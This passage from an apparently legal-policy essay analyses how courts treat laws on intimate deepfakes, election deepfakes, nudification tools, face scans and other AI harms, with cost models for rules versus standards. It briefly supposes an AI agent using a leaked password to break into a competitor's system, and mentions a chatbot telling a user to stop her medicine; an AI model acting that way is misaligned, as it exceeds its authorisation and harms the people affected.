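Courts applied these tests to state laws against sharing real intimate images, often called revenge porn laws, before most deepfake laws existed. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the defendant used a former girlfriend's passwords to get a video of her having sex and then spread it. Minnesota asked its supreme court to treat such images as a new kind of unprotected speech, "substantial invasions of privacy". The court refused, citing *Stevens*, but upheld the law under strict scrutiny.

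*The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026), which argues against the nudification ban, quotes the passages that explain why. The law applied only if the person shown had not consented and the defendant knew, or should have known, that she reasonably expected privacy when he obtained or created the image. He also had to share it intentionally, so careless or reckless sharing was not a crime. The law covered only private speech, and its seven exemptions protected journalists, scientists, artists, and patients seeking treatment, among others.

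To prove the "intent" in that list, the prosecutor had to show that the defendant meant to share the video, but not that he meant to hurt anyone by it. The basic offence did not require proof that the woman suffered either, but it could become a felony if he intended to harass her or she incurred a financial loss.

The Illinois Supreme Court had ruled directly on motive a year earlier, in *People v. Austin*. Bethany Austin's fiancé received messages that also appeared on her tablet, and among them she found nude photographs that another woman had sent him. After the engagement ended, she mailed copies to his family to show them why. She argued that the law should require malice. The court rejected her argument by five votes to two, saying that the victim's injury is the same whatever the motive. It relied on clauses much like Minnesota's. The Illinois law required that the person sharing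 the image act intentionally, have obtained it in circumstances where a reasonable person would understand that it was private, and know, or have reason to know, that the woman pictured had not agreed. The law also exempted uses such as reporting a crime.

*Austin* is the less secure of the two precedents. The majority applied only intermediate scrutiny because it saw the law as a privacy rule that depended on consent instead of content. But deciding whether the law covers an image requires looking at what the image shows, and the two dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny. *Casillas* is more useful to other legislatures because Minnesota's law survived strict scrutiny.

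Neither case was about fakes. A judge cannot simply apply *Casillas* to Ana's case, because the sender started from a picture she had posted publicly and could hardly have known that she expected privacy in it. The closest precedent is *United States v. Anderson* (2014), in which a man pasted a child's face onto a picture of adults having sex and sent it to her. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, doubted that the image was automatically unprotected but upheld his conviction under strict scrutiny because of the harm such images do to the child. Under the same reasoning, a law against sharing fake nudes of adults would have a good chance of being upheld if it has a consent clause, though the state's interest in protecting children is unusually strong.

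### Election deepfakes

More than half of the states regulate deceptive AI-made material about elections, and these laws have done much worse in court. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal judges have blocked California's and Hawaii's laws because they could deter parody and satire. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted one in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. California then passed a law against knowingly or recklessly distributing deceptive election material that was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The law exempted satire only if it carried a prominent label. Kohls sued, and a federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025.

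California's law covered only content likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects, but a court still struck it down. Almost any effective criticism of a candidate is likely to do such harm, and voters are supposed to hear it. Hawaii's law had a similar clause about the risk of harming a candidate. Both laws also required a judge to decide, shortly before an election, which political jokes were deceptive.

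Minnesota's election deepfake law has survived so far, but only because no court has decided whether it is constitutional. The law forbids sharing a deepfake of someone without their consent shortly before an election, if the maker intended it to injure a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and a state legislator challenged this law too. Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend it in January 2025 without deciding the constitutional question, as PYMNTS noted, and the Eighth Circuit affirmed her decision in 2026. Musk's company X also sued, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (Weld, 2025) reports that a judge declined to rule for X early in the case, in December 2025, because X had not shown that the law could harm it.

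### Does a law about speech need a harm element?

These rulings seem to create a dilemma for legislators. Fixed rules make cases easy to decide because they don't require proof of harm or intent, but *Alvarez* suggests that judges won't consider a restriction on speech narrow unless it requires at least one of them. The table shows whether the laws that courts have considered fit this pattern.

| Law | Consent | What the defendant must know or intend | Harm element | Result |
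|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, real intimate images | Only sharing without consent is a crime | Meant to share; knew or should have known that she expected privacy | None for the basic offence | Upheld |
| Illinois, real intimate images | The same | Meant to share; knew or should have known that she had not agreed | None | Upheld |
| California, election deepfakes | Not the test | Knew the material was false, or was reckless about it | Likely harm to a candidate or to confidence in the election | Struck down |
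| Hawaii, election deepfakes | Not the test | Recklessness | Risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Blocked |
| Minnesota, election deepfakes | Only deepfakes made without consent | Knew it was a deepfake, or was reckless about it | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the election | Validity undecided |
| Minnesota, nudification tools | Irrelevant | Nothing | None for the state's penalty | Paused; validity undecided |

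The first two laws survived and the next two fared worse, which is the reverse of what we would expect if a harm element were the deciding factor. The main difference is the subject, since a naked photograph of a private person adds nothing to public debate, while a video about a candidate may add a lot. The courts also treated harm differently. In the intimate-image cases, the states had to convince the court that sharing such pictures without consent generally does serious damage, but prosecutors did not then have to prove it for each victim. The medal law failed partly because most lies about medals hurt nobody in particular.

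A legislature can also rely on a harm that the law already recognises even when nobody suffers a loss. In 2021 the Eighth Circuit upheld an Iowa ban on lying to get into farm buildings because the lie leads to a trespass, which is a legal injury even if the visitor damages nothing. The reasoning is close to that in *Rosenbach*, which treated the violation of a right as a sufficient injury.

So the harm element is easier to drop from a speech law than *Alvarez* implies, at least where the forbidden act nearly always hurts someone, but consent and knowledge are harder to drop. Keeping them adds little difficulty to a suit by a victim like Ana against the sender, because she can testify that she never agreed and he plainly knew what he was sending. They are a much bigger obstacle in a case against a company whose software made the picture automatically. Minnesota left them out of its ban on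 tools, which is now before the Eighth Circuit.

### xAI v. Ellison

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. Its complaint called the ban a content-based restriction that covers far too much. According to Fortune (2026), xAI objected that the definition of "intimate part" includes parts of the body that people routinely show in public. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* mentions one of its examples, an AI-made picture of the politicians JD Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. xAI also complained that a company could be liable for what users made in spite of its safeguards, and that the ban reaches some images made with consent.

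Judge Donovan Frank ruled against xAI three times. On 31 July, he refused an emergency order because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). On 4 September, he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the ban against xAI while the case continued. The delay again counted against xAI because it suggested that the company did not really fear irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later repair. Frank also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI appealed the same day, and Frank then refused to suspend the ban during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during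 appeal*, 2026).

By then xAI had changed its product. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that the company said it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and increased moderation of their image-editing prompts by more than 10%. This is some of the clearest evidence that a fixed rule with a large penalty can change what an AI company does within weeks. The change also weakened xAI's case for urgent relief, because a company that has already adapted is in less danger of a $500,000 penalty. But the added moderation may also affect lawful pictures, and the company has not said how many.

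Frank did not rule on the First Amendment. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and said he would consider them soon, because the state had asked him to dismiss the case.

The Eighth Circuit acted first, on 2 October, when it granted the injunction that Frank had refused, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). No later ruling seems to have appeared by early December.

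The judges who issued the order probably thought xAI had a serious argument, because a court asked to suspend a state law normally considers whether the challenger is likely to win. Yet earlier in 2026 the same court had overturned an injunction in another free speech case because the challengers had not separately proved irreparable harm, the point on which xAI lost before Frank. The order gives no reasons, so it is unclear how the judges dealt with that point or whether they expect the ban to fall. The order's reach is also uncertain. News reports describe the whole ban as paused, but xAI had originally asked for protection only for itself, and the attorney general is the only defendant. A woman who wants to sue a nudification service under the ban's private right of action could therefore argue that the order does not stop her.

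### The arguments over Minnesota's ban

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues first that the ban does not restrict xAI's speech, because Grok's image generator is a tool and supplying a tool is conduct. Courts have taken roughly this view of code for printing guns and software that breaks copy protection. Users may be speaking when they make pictures, but the state says xAI cannot defend their rights because its own terms forbid nudifying real people.

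The comparison with copy protection is imperfect. A program that unlocks a DVD does the same thing whatever is on the disc, but whether the nudification ban applies depends on what the finished picture shows. A state that banned cameras capable of photographing protests could not defend the ban by calling a camera a tool. The Supreme Court has also struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, although Minnesota replies that the challenger in that case was a newspaper. The "tool" argument would be much stronger if the ban covered only products built and sold for digitally undressing people.

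Minnesota also argues that the ban would pass even strict scrutiny, because weaker laws do not work as well. Three women told legislators that a man they had trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them and of dozens of other women. One of the three missed two months of work and went into debt. The state argues that laws against sharing such images come too late, since the injury begins when the software makes the picture and more than half of victims do not know who was responsible. Ana's case supports this argument, since a working ban on the tool might have prevented the picture.

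The state's answers on breadth are less convincing. xAI gave the example of satirists depicting a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The state replies that people may make that picture with Photoshop, which seems to concede that the ban prevents Grok from making it. The state also argues that the ban exempts all parody because it covers only realistic images. But the test is whether a reasonable person would believe that the intimate part belongs to the individual, and a viewer could believe that about the bare chest of a governor depicted as a sumo wrestler while knowing that he has never been one. On consent, the state says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take a photograph, but a photograph cannot show a surgery patient how she would look afterwards.

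The state also misdescribes *Casillas*, citing it for the claim that nonconsensual sexual images are unprotected, which the Minnesota Supreme Court declined to hold. Masnick makes better use of the case, pointing out that the nudification ban lacks the limits the court relied on, above all consent and intent. He accepts that the apps are harmful and thinks a law aimed only at AI-made images of child sexual abuse might have survived.

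He may still be too confident in calling the ban clearly unconstitutional. xAI has challenged the whole law before anyone has applied it to the company, and such a challenge succeeds only if the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Grok made millions of sexualised pictures, many of real women who had not consented, and xAI has not said how many satirical or consensual pictures the ban would stop. The law professor Jeff Kosseff told MPR News (2026) that Minnesota probably has a stronger case than California had, because California's law covered political speech.

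The bikini pictures that the ban may cover are the hardest to classify. No court has held that a state may forbid a fake picture of a woman in a swimsuit, and each such picture could count in xAI's favor in the comparison. Exceptions for proven consent and satire would strengthen the state's position without excluding these pictures from the ban.

### Is a face scan speech?

BIPA also restricts what companies do with pictures, and Clearview AI argued that it therefore restricts speech, comparing its face search to other search engines. In 2021 Judge Pamela Meyerson of the state trial court in Chicago rejected this argument in a case brought by the ACLU. She accepted that the First Amendment gave some protection to making faceprints, since it was a step towards producing search results. But she held that BIPA was content-neutral and had only an incidental effect on speech, so it faced intermediate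 scrutiny, which it passed. Clearview could still gather and republish the photographs, and needed consent only to extract biometric data from them. A federal judge reached a similar conclusion in the class action the following year.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) supports a respectable argument against this reasoning. The Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using pharmacy records in their marketing, and wrote that creating and passing on information is speech, and a faceprint is information. But Vermont had singled out marketers and their message, whereas BIPA applies to a shop, a railway and a search engine regardless of what they want to say. BIPA's exemptions for banks and government contractors favour some users of face data over others, though not because of their opinions.

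Meyerson's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no higher court reviewed it because the case settled in 2022. A future defendant might be more sympathetic than Clearview. For example, BIPA has no exemption for journalism, so a newspaper that used face recognition to identify officials in a leaked video would need written consent from each of them. A court might well find BIPA unconstitutional as applied to the newspaper without striking it down for other uses.

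An ordinary BIPA claim hardly raises a free speech problem, because an employer who scans a worker's finger is not expressing anything, and neither is a shop that scans Ana's face at the door. Illinois could therefore let people sue without proving harm, and did not have to show a court that every failure to get a signed release hurts someone.

### Section 230

Platforms have a second defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. It in effect bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of material that somebody else provided. If a user posts a defamatory message on X, the victim can sue the user but not X. Section 230 also overrides state laws that conflict with it. In August 2025 the judge in Kohls's case struck down a companion California law on this ground. That law had required large platforms to remove or label certain election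 deepfakes.

Congress can make exceptions to Section 230, but states cannot. The 48-hour removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act is therefore useful to victims, while a state that copied it would invite a lawsuit. Section 230 already has an exception for intellectual property, which Mara, the singer whose voice somebody copied, would want to use against the streaming service that keeps the song up. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers state laws on voices and likenesses. The Third Circuit held that it does, in a suit by a television presenter whose photograph appeared in dating advertisements. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and most of the big platforms' headquarters, has limited the exception to federal intellectual property law. The NO FAKES bill would help Mara by making her right a federal one.

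Section 230 protects a service only from liability for other people's material. A company that helps create the material is responsible for its own contribution. Section 230 therefore mostly does not block BIPA claims, since the company itself measures the face. Image generators are harder to classify because the user supplies a photograph and a short instruction, while the software generates the entire naked body. The resulting picture does not seem to be wholly the user's, although no appeals court appears to have settled the question.

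An AI company may struggle to rely on both the First Amendment and Section 230. xAI's complaint refers to "images and videos that users create", which would suit a Section 230 defence, but Minnesota quotes the same words to argue that xAI is not the speaker. If xAI claimed the pictures as its own expression, it would strengthen its First Amendment claim but weaken any claim to be merely a host. It has avoided that choice so far. The docket summary in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment theories, whereas X also relied on Section 230 when it challenged Minnesota's election law.

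### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Federal law is supreme over state law, so Congress could override many of these statutes without any ruling on free speech. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told officials to draft a federal law that would replace state AI laws but leave those on child safety in place. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, and Congress does not seem to have passed a general override since.

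The Justice Department has used the courts instead. In April 2026 it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on AI discrimination. Days later, all sides asked to suspend the deadlines because the state's legislators might replace the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Colorado will not enforce the law until the court rules on xAI's request to block it. Colorado's law is a standard, since it requires "reasonable care", so drafting a law as a standard does not protect a state from federal opposition.

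In Minnesota the federal government has been more cautious. In August it filed a statement of interest, which lets it give its views without joining the case, and compared the state's ban with federal laws against the same abuse, according to Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026). The president signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so he has an obvious reason to avoid appearing to defend nudification software.

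The reach of a future federal override would depend on how it defines an AI law. BIPA regulates scans and never mentions AI, and a company violates it in the same way with a fingerprint reader from 2008 as with a neural network. The 2025 House bill would have exempted laws that treat AI like other technology that does the same job, and there is a good argument that BIPA would have qualified.

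## Which other AI harms suit fixed rules

Under BIPA, a court can settle a dispute over a fingerprint clock by checking for a signed form, but six years of litigation have not settled whether the law covers the numbers in Apple's Photos app. A legislature considering fixed rules for another AI harm needs a way to predict whether disputes will be as easy to resolve as the first or as hard as the second. Economists have a partial answer, which starts from the costs of writing and applying a law.

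### What a rule costs

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. The legislature decides what a rule forbids once, in advance. Each court decides what a standard forbids after the event, and anyone who wants to know beforehand whether she may act has to work it out too. Rules therefore usually take more work to write but less to apply.

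Suppose a state wants to regulate face scans (the figures are invented). Researching and drafting a consent rule costs $2 million, and a court can decide each case for $1,000 by checking for a consent form. A duty to "take reasonable care with face scans" costs only $200,000 to draft, but each case costs $10,000 because both sides need experts. The rule costs $1.8 million more at the start and saves $9,000 a case, so it breaks even at 200 cases.

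| Number of cases | Total cost of the fixed rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2.05 million | $0.7 million |
| 200 | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| 5,000 | $7 million | $50.2 million |

Counting lawsuits understates the advantage, because most people subject to a law never go to court. If 20,000 employers each need legal advice, and the advice costs $300 under the rule and $3,000 under the standard, the rule saves them another $54 million. Many employers would guess rather than pay $3,000. Kaplow's second point is that people are more likely to do what the law requires when they can find out cheaply what that is. For example, Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, an article against hurried technology laws, mentions that from 1995 to 1998 Montana told drivers to keep to a reasonable speed instead of giving them a number. The state's supreme court then threw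 out the conviction of a man who had driven at 85 miles an hour, because the law was too vague for him to know what speed was illegal.

Against these savings stand the cases that a rule gets wrong. Some are harmless acts that it forbids anyway, such as scanning a shopper who would gladly have agreed. Others are harmful acts that it misses, such as a scan of the veins in a finger, which BIPA's list leaves out. A court applying a standard could look at the facts and decide at least some of these correctly. Suppose the rule gives the wrong answer in one case out of ten and each mistake costs $5,000. Errors then cost $500 a case on average, the saving falls to $8,500, and the rule needs about 212 cases to break even. If each mistake costs $90,000, errors use up the entire saving and no number of cases makes the rule worthwhile. In general, a rule is the cheaper choice when

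number of cases × (saving per case − cost of errors per case) > extra cost of writing the rule

Rules as such are not to blame for all these errors. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes how much detail a law contains from whether lawmakers supply that detail before or after people act, two questions that are often confused. A legislature could write a long rule with a clause about veins and an exception for willing shoppers, and a court could apply a standard crudely. People dislike blunt rules mostly because they are short. But legislators have reason to write short rules about new technology, because they do not yet know enough to write long ones.

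### When a fixed rule works well

Cases are easy to decide when the forbidden act is observable. A court can check, for example, whether there is a signed release on file. Some acts, though, are observable only to certain people. Ana could not see whether the shop's camera had turned her face into a template, but an inspector with access to the system could. When the act happens inside software, a rule works better if a public authority can enforce it, or if the company must keep records that a claimant can demand.

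Fixed rules produce few errors when nearly every instance of the act involves the same wrong. Fake nudes made without consent easily meet this condition. It is the most important condition, but how strictly it should apply depends on the cost of compliance. BIPA covers many workers who do not mind being scanned, but this wastes little when a form costs their employer a few dollars. A ban gives the employer no cheap way to comply, so a legislature should be more certain that the act is nearly always wrong before passing one.

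Whether the wrongdoer can be identified mainly helps legislators decide whom a rule should address. When the people who do the harm are hard to find, legislators can put the duty on someone easier to find, as Congress did when it gave platforms 48 hours to remove a fake nude. Many people would also make an identifiable wrongdoer a condition for using a fixed rule, but the lack of one is a doubtful reason to prefer a standard, since a negligence claimant needs a defendant just as much.

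When a law permits an act only with consent, that consent must be meaningful. BIPA lets an employer make signing a condition of the job. The Illinois General Assembly later defined consent better in the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which covers AI in therapy. A patient's consent must be written, informed, specific and revocable. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among other things does not count, and neither does an agreement obtained by deception. This definition addresses the problem of people who click without reading. It cannot help someone who understands the form but needs the job, because only a ban would protect her.

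The last condition is a stable technology. A rule that goes out of date applies to fewer cases, so at 100 cases a year the consent rule in the example must last two years to break even. Dickinson describes some early elevator laws. Minnesota required licensed attendants in 1901, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and in 1919 New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning. Laws about elevator attendants became largely irrelevant once passengers could press the buttons themselves.

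A technology can change greatly, however, without making a rule obsolete. In 1991 Congress restricted telephone calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission decided that those words cover voices cloned with AI, so Congress did not have to amend the law. "Scan of face geometry" has adapted less well to new technology because it describes a method of recognising people, while "artificial voice" describes what the recipient hears. Legislatures need to describe the act in terms that do not depend on how the machine works.

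Six other AI harms meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Harm | What a rule can name in advance | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition at work | The act | Deciding which other settings to cover |
| An AI agent that breaks into outside computers | The act | Nobody may have intended the break-in |
| Voice-clone fraud | The act, which is already illegal | Finding the caller |
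| AI therapy | Offering a service as therapy | The same advice under another name |
| Companion chatbots for minors | A few acts, such as sexual role-play | Dependence is an outcome |
| Discriminatory hiring software | Little beyond a duty to give notice | Discrimination is an outcome, and people define it differently |

### Acts that a law can name

Some companies sell software that infers employees' emotions from their faces or voices, for example to tell a call centre manager which workers sound irritated. The EU has prohibited this since February 2025 under Article 5 of its AI Act, to which it later added the nudification ban. The online guide *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices* explains that the ban on inferring emotions depends on the setting. It applies in workplaces and in education unless the system has a medical or safety purpose, and nobody has to show that a worker was harmed. The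 same article bans manipulative AI only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The drafters could define exactly what inferring a worker's emotions is, but manipulation is much harder to distinguish from ordinary advertising, so they defined it partly by its results.

There is a good argument that emotion recognition at work is wrong nearly every time. A worker may lose a bonus because the software misread her frown, and even an accurate reading reveals feelings she had chosen to keep from her employer. The ban sensibly has no exception for consent, because it is hard to refuse an employer. It also covers companies that put such systems on the market, so a regulator can often build a case from a vendor's sales brochure.

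The choice of settings is easier to criticize. The digital rights campaign group EDRi complains in *AI Omnibus deal* that legislators amended the AI Act in 2026 without addressing emotion recognition used on "people on the move" (migrants and refugees). Someone at a border can refuse even less easily than an office worker. Outside work and education, the Act treats emotion recognition as a high-risk use, and companies must comply with the duties for such uses by 2 December 2027, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The EU and Illinois both identified the act they wanted to regulate, but they disagreed about medical settings. The EU exempts medical purposes, while the Illinois therapy law forbids therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states".

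An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing websites and filling in forms. A travel company might tell its agent to find cheap hotel rates, and the agent might find a leaked password and use it to log in to a competitor's booking system. This act is easy to name, access logs record it, and it is almost always wrong unless the owner has asked someone to test the system's security. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 made unauthorised access a crime, but the offence requires a person to gain access intentionally, and nobody at the travel company intended a break-in. A victim who sues under the Act must also usually show a loss of at least $5,000.

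A better rule would make an agent's operator liable for any access the agent gains by getting past a password or similar barrier without permission. The victim would have to prove the entry and trace the agent to its operator, but would not have to prove what the operator knew or intended. Liability should be civil, since it would be unjust to imprison people for a break-in they did not intend.

The rule would have to cover only the bypassing of technical barriers, as Dickinson's history of the 1986 Act shows. Congress wrote the Act for hackers who broke into government systems and later extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. Employers and prosecutors began to argue that a person "exceeds authorized access" by breaking an employer's computer policy, which could have made it a crime to check private email at work. The Supreme Court did not reject this reading until 2021,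 when it ruled six to three in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for his own purposes. If a rule about agents covered violations of a website's terms of use, companies could break it by letting an agent read a page that the terms put off limits.

Dickinson takes the episode as proof that narrow laws about technology spread to conduct lawmakers never had in mind. But much of the trouble came from the term "authorized" access, which is closer to a standard than to a fixed rule because it left courts to work out, case by case, what a computer's owner had allowed.

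Voice-clone fraud is just as easy to name, but a new prohibition would add very little. Suppose a caller uses a copy of a young man's voice to ask his grandmother for $4,000 in bail money. The caller has committed fraud, and the law of fraud applies to lies in any form, as Dickinson says. The difficulty for the police is catching the caller, who may be in another country.

Since October 2024, Britain has instead required banks and other payment firms to refund most victims whom a fraudster tricks into sending money between UK accounts, up to £85,000. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost. The grandmother would have to show that someone deceived her into making the payment, but not who he was or that either bank had been careless. A bank can refuse if she was grossly negligent. She must also have lost money, but this harm requirement is very easy to meet when the loss is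 on her bank statement. A harm requirement matters much more in a case about a face scan, where the loss is hard to see and harder to value. The duty to refund also gives banks a reason to hold suspicious payments, though fraudsters can get around it by asking for cash or gift cards.

### Conversations with a chatbot

Illinois's therapy law has been in force since August 2025. *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from the state's licensing department (IDFPR), presents it as a way to protect patients. Nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it talk to patients therapeutically or make decisions alone. They must review and approve any treatment plan it writes, and the patient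 must consent before AI helps with a recorded or transcribed session.

Licensing laws have long worked this way. A state can stop an unlicensed surgeon before he injures anyone. The department can impose up to $10,000 per violation, and the Act requires it to consider "the degree of harm" in setting the amount. A company that harms no one can therefore still break the law, but it will probably pay a smaller penalty. This avoids the main problem with BIPA's fixed sums, but every case that reaches a penalty hearing will involve an argument about harm.

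The rule works well against an app that calls itself an AI therapist, but it is much less clear whether it covers a general chatbot that comforts someone after a panic attack. The Act defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health, which might include such comfort. But it exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and it limits therapeutic communication to a "clinical or professional setting". A company could rename its therapist a wellness companion without changing the software and have a plausible defence. Ana, whose chatbot told her to stop taking her medicine, would have trouble showing that anyone had offered her therapy. Even if she succeeded, the Act gives her no express private right of action, and the penalty would go to the department.

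The ban may also cover some services that help people. In a Dartmouth College trial reported in 2025, people with depression who used a purpose-built therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, and researchers monitored that chatbot, while most apps have no such oversight. Still, many potential users have no therapist to go to instead. Untested apps sold as treatment meet the condition that nearly every instance be wrong, but AI therapy in general probably does not. A rule that allowed products with good results in clinical trials, as the law does for medicines, would lead to fewer mistakes.

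Companion chatbots, such as the one in Megan Garcia's lawsuit, simulate a friend or romantic partner and are even harder to govern with fixed rules. Under a 2025 California law, an operator that knows a user is a minor must tell her she is talking to AI, remind her at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images. People can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater. BIPA sets the same sum for a negligent violation, but the California law limits claims to people who suffered an "injury in fact" as a result of the violation. A girl who never got her reminders would therefore still have to prove causation by showing what they would have changed.

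Most of the acts California could name in a rule, such as leaving out a reminder, do little harm to children. Dependence does more damage, but it builds up over thousands of messages, nearly all of which would look harmless in court if read individually.

A legislature could ban companion chatbots for minors, and the rule would be clear. Consent is a poor alternative because a 14-year-old cannot judge the risk and his parents may not know about the chatbot. But companies would have to enforce a ban by checking the age of every user, including adults who would rather not hand over identification. The ban would also have to distinguish a companion from a friendly homework helper. Narrower rules against sexual role-play with a child, or claiming to be human when a child asks, are easier to defend because both acts are always wrong. Dependence on a chatbot suits a standard better than a fixed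 rule, because a court would need to look at how the company designed the product and what it knew about the user.

### Hiring software

Illinois's law on AI in employment, *Public Act 103-0804*, has been in force since January 2026. Employers may not use AI that "has the effect of" discriminating on grounds such as race or sex, or use zip codes as a proxy for those characteristics. They must also tell employees when they use AI for decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal.

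The main provision concerns an outcome, so observing how the software treats one applicant cannot show whether an employer has broken it. Someone has to compare results across groups and decide which differences are unlawful, and there is no agreed measure. Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible.

Two tests of fairness, treating equally qualified people alike and selecting men and women at equal rates, can conflict. For example, a hundred men and a hundred women might apply for a job that requires a certificate, which 60 of the men and 30 of the women have. Software that selects exactly the certificate holders treats equally qualified people alike, but it selects women half as often as men. If it instead selects 45 men and 45 women, the rates are equal, but 15 qualified men are rejected and 15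 of the women selected have no certificate. No program can satisfy both tests as long as the two groups hold the certificate at different rates. A legislature could choose one test and set a numerical threshold for it, which would make the law easier to apply but would also decide a serious political question that the software did not create.

The provision on zip codes looks closer to a fixed rule, but it forbids using them only "as a proxy", so someone must still show what they were a proxy for. A warehouse could answer that it used them to estimate commutes. Software can also guess a neighbourhood from the name of a school. Only the notice provision works like BIPA, because compliance depends on whether the employer told its employees. Notice doesn't stop discrimination by itself, but it can help a worker who was passed over for promotion ask about the software's part in the decision.

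Other governments have also avoided a simple ban. Colorado enacted a duty of reasonable care but is not currently enforcing it. New York City requires annual bias audits. The EU classes recruitment software, like most emotion recognition, as high-risk and will regulate how companies build and check it.

### Other ways to make a claim easier to prove

When only the outcome is objectionable, a victim needs help proving breach and causation more than a list of forbidden acts. Courts applying negligence law can already consider everything relevant to a companion chatbot or a hiring tool, including what the company knew, but victims rarely have the evidence they need. Courts have sometimes eased this burden by presuming carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness. Dickinson gives the example of lawsuits over Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly,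 which a federal court allowed to proceed even though the claimants' expert could not say for certain which software fault was responsible. The presumption suits chatbots less well than cars, because a sound car does not speed up by itself, while even a carefully built chatbot sometimes gives a bad answer.

Dickinson describes a test, proposed by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, for judging an AI system without looking inside it. The system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the average across all humans and machines doing the same task, weighted by how much of the task each does. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles and self-driving cars have one. When humans drive 90% of the miles, the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, so a new model with 1.5 crashes passes. Once machines drive 90% of the miles, the average falls to 1.1 and the same model fails. The test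 gets stricter as the technology improves, without new legislation. But it requires a reliable count of harms, which exists for car crashes and not for damaging conversations.

Strict liability goes further, because a company is liable however careful it was. The victim must still prove an injury and its cause, so it would not help Ana over the face scan. It fits physical injuries and break-ins by agents much better. Even Dickinson, who opposes most new statutes, thinks courts could apply it to AI systems that physically injure people. AI Frontiers describes a Rhode Island bill that would have come close to strict liability. It would have made developers liable for what their AI did to people who weren't using it, if a human doing the same thing would have been acting negligently or intentionally. The bill would have covered the competitor whose booking system the travel company's agent entered,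 but not Ana, because she was using the chatbot that misled her.

The European Commission instead tried to make causation easier to prove. Its AI liability directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts presume a link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In Ana's case, the presumption would have helped her connect the developer's carelessness to the bad answer, but she would still have had to prove that the answer led her to stop the medicine and that stopping it put her in the hospital.

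The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Part of the idea survives in the EU's revised law on defective products, which lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The law covers software and is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026.

A duty of loyalty works differently, by forbidding those who owe it to serve themselves at the expense of the people who trust them. Lawyers and trustees already owe this duty, and Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, in *Against AI Half Measures*, want companies that build and deploy AI to owe it too. They cite a 2023 bill in Congress that would forbid designing technology in a way that "substantially conflicts with the best interests of a person" who uses a company's platform. They also argue that the duty helps plaintiffs establish standing, because courts can treat a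 betrayal of trust as a concrete injury even if the person betrayed loses nothing else.

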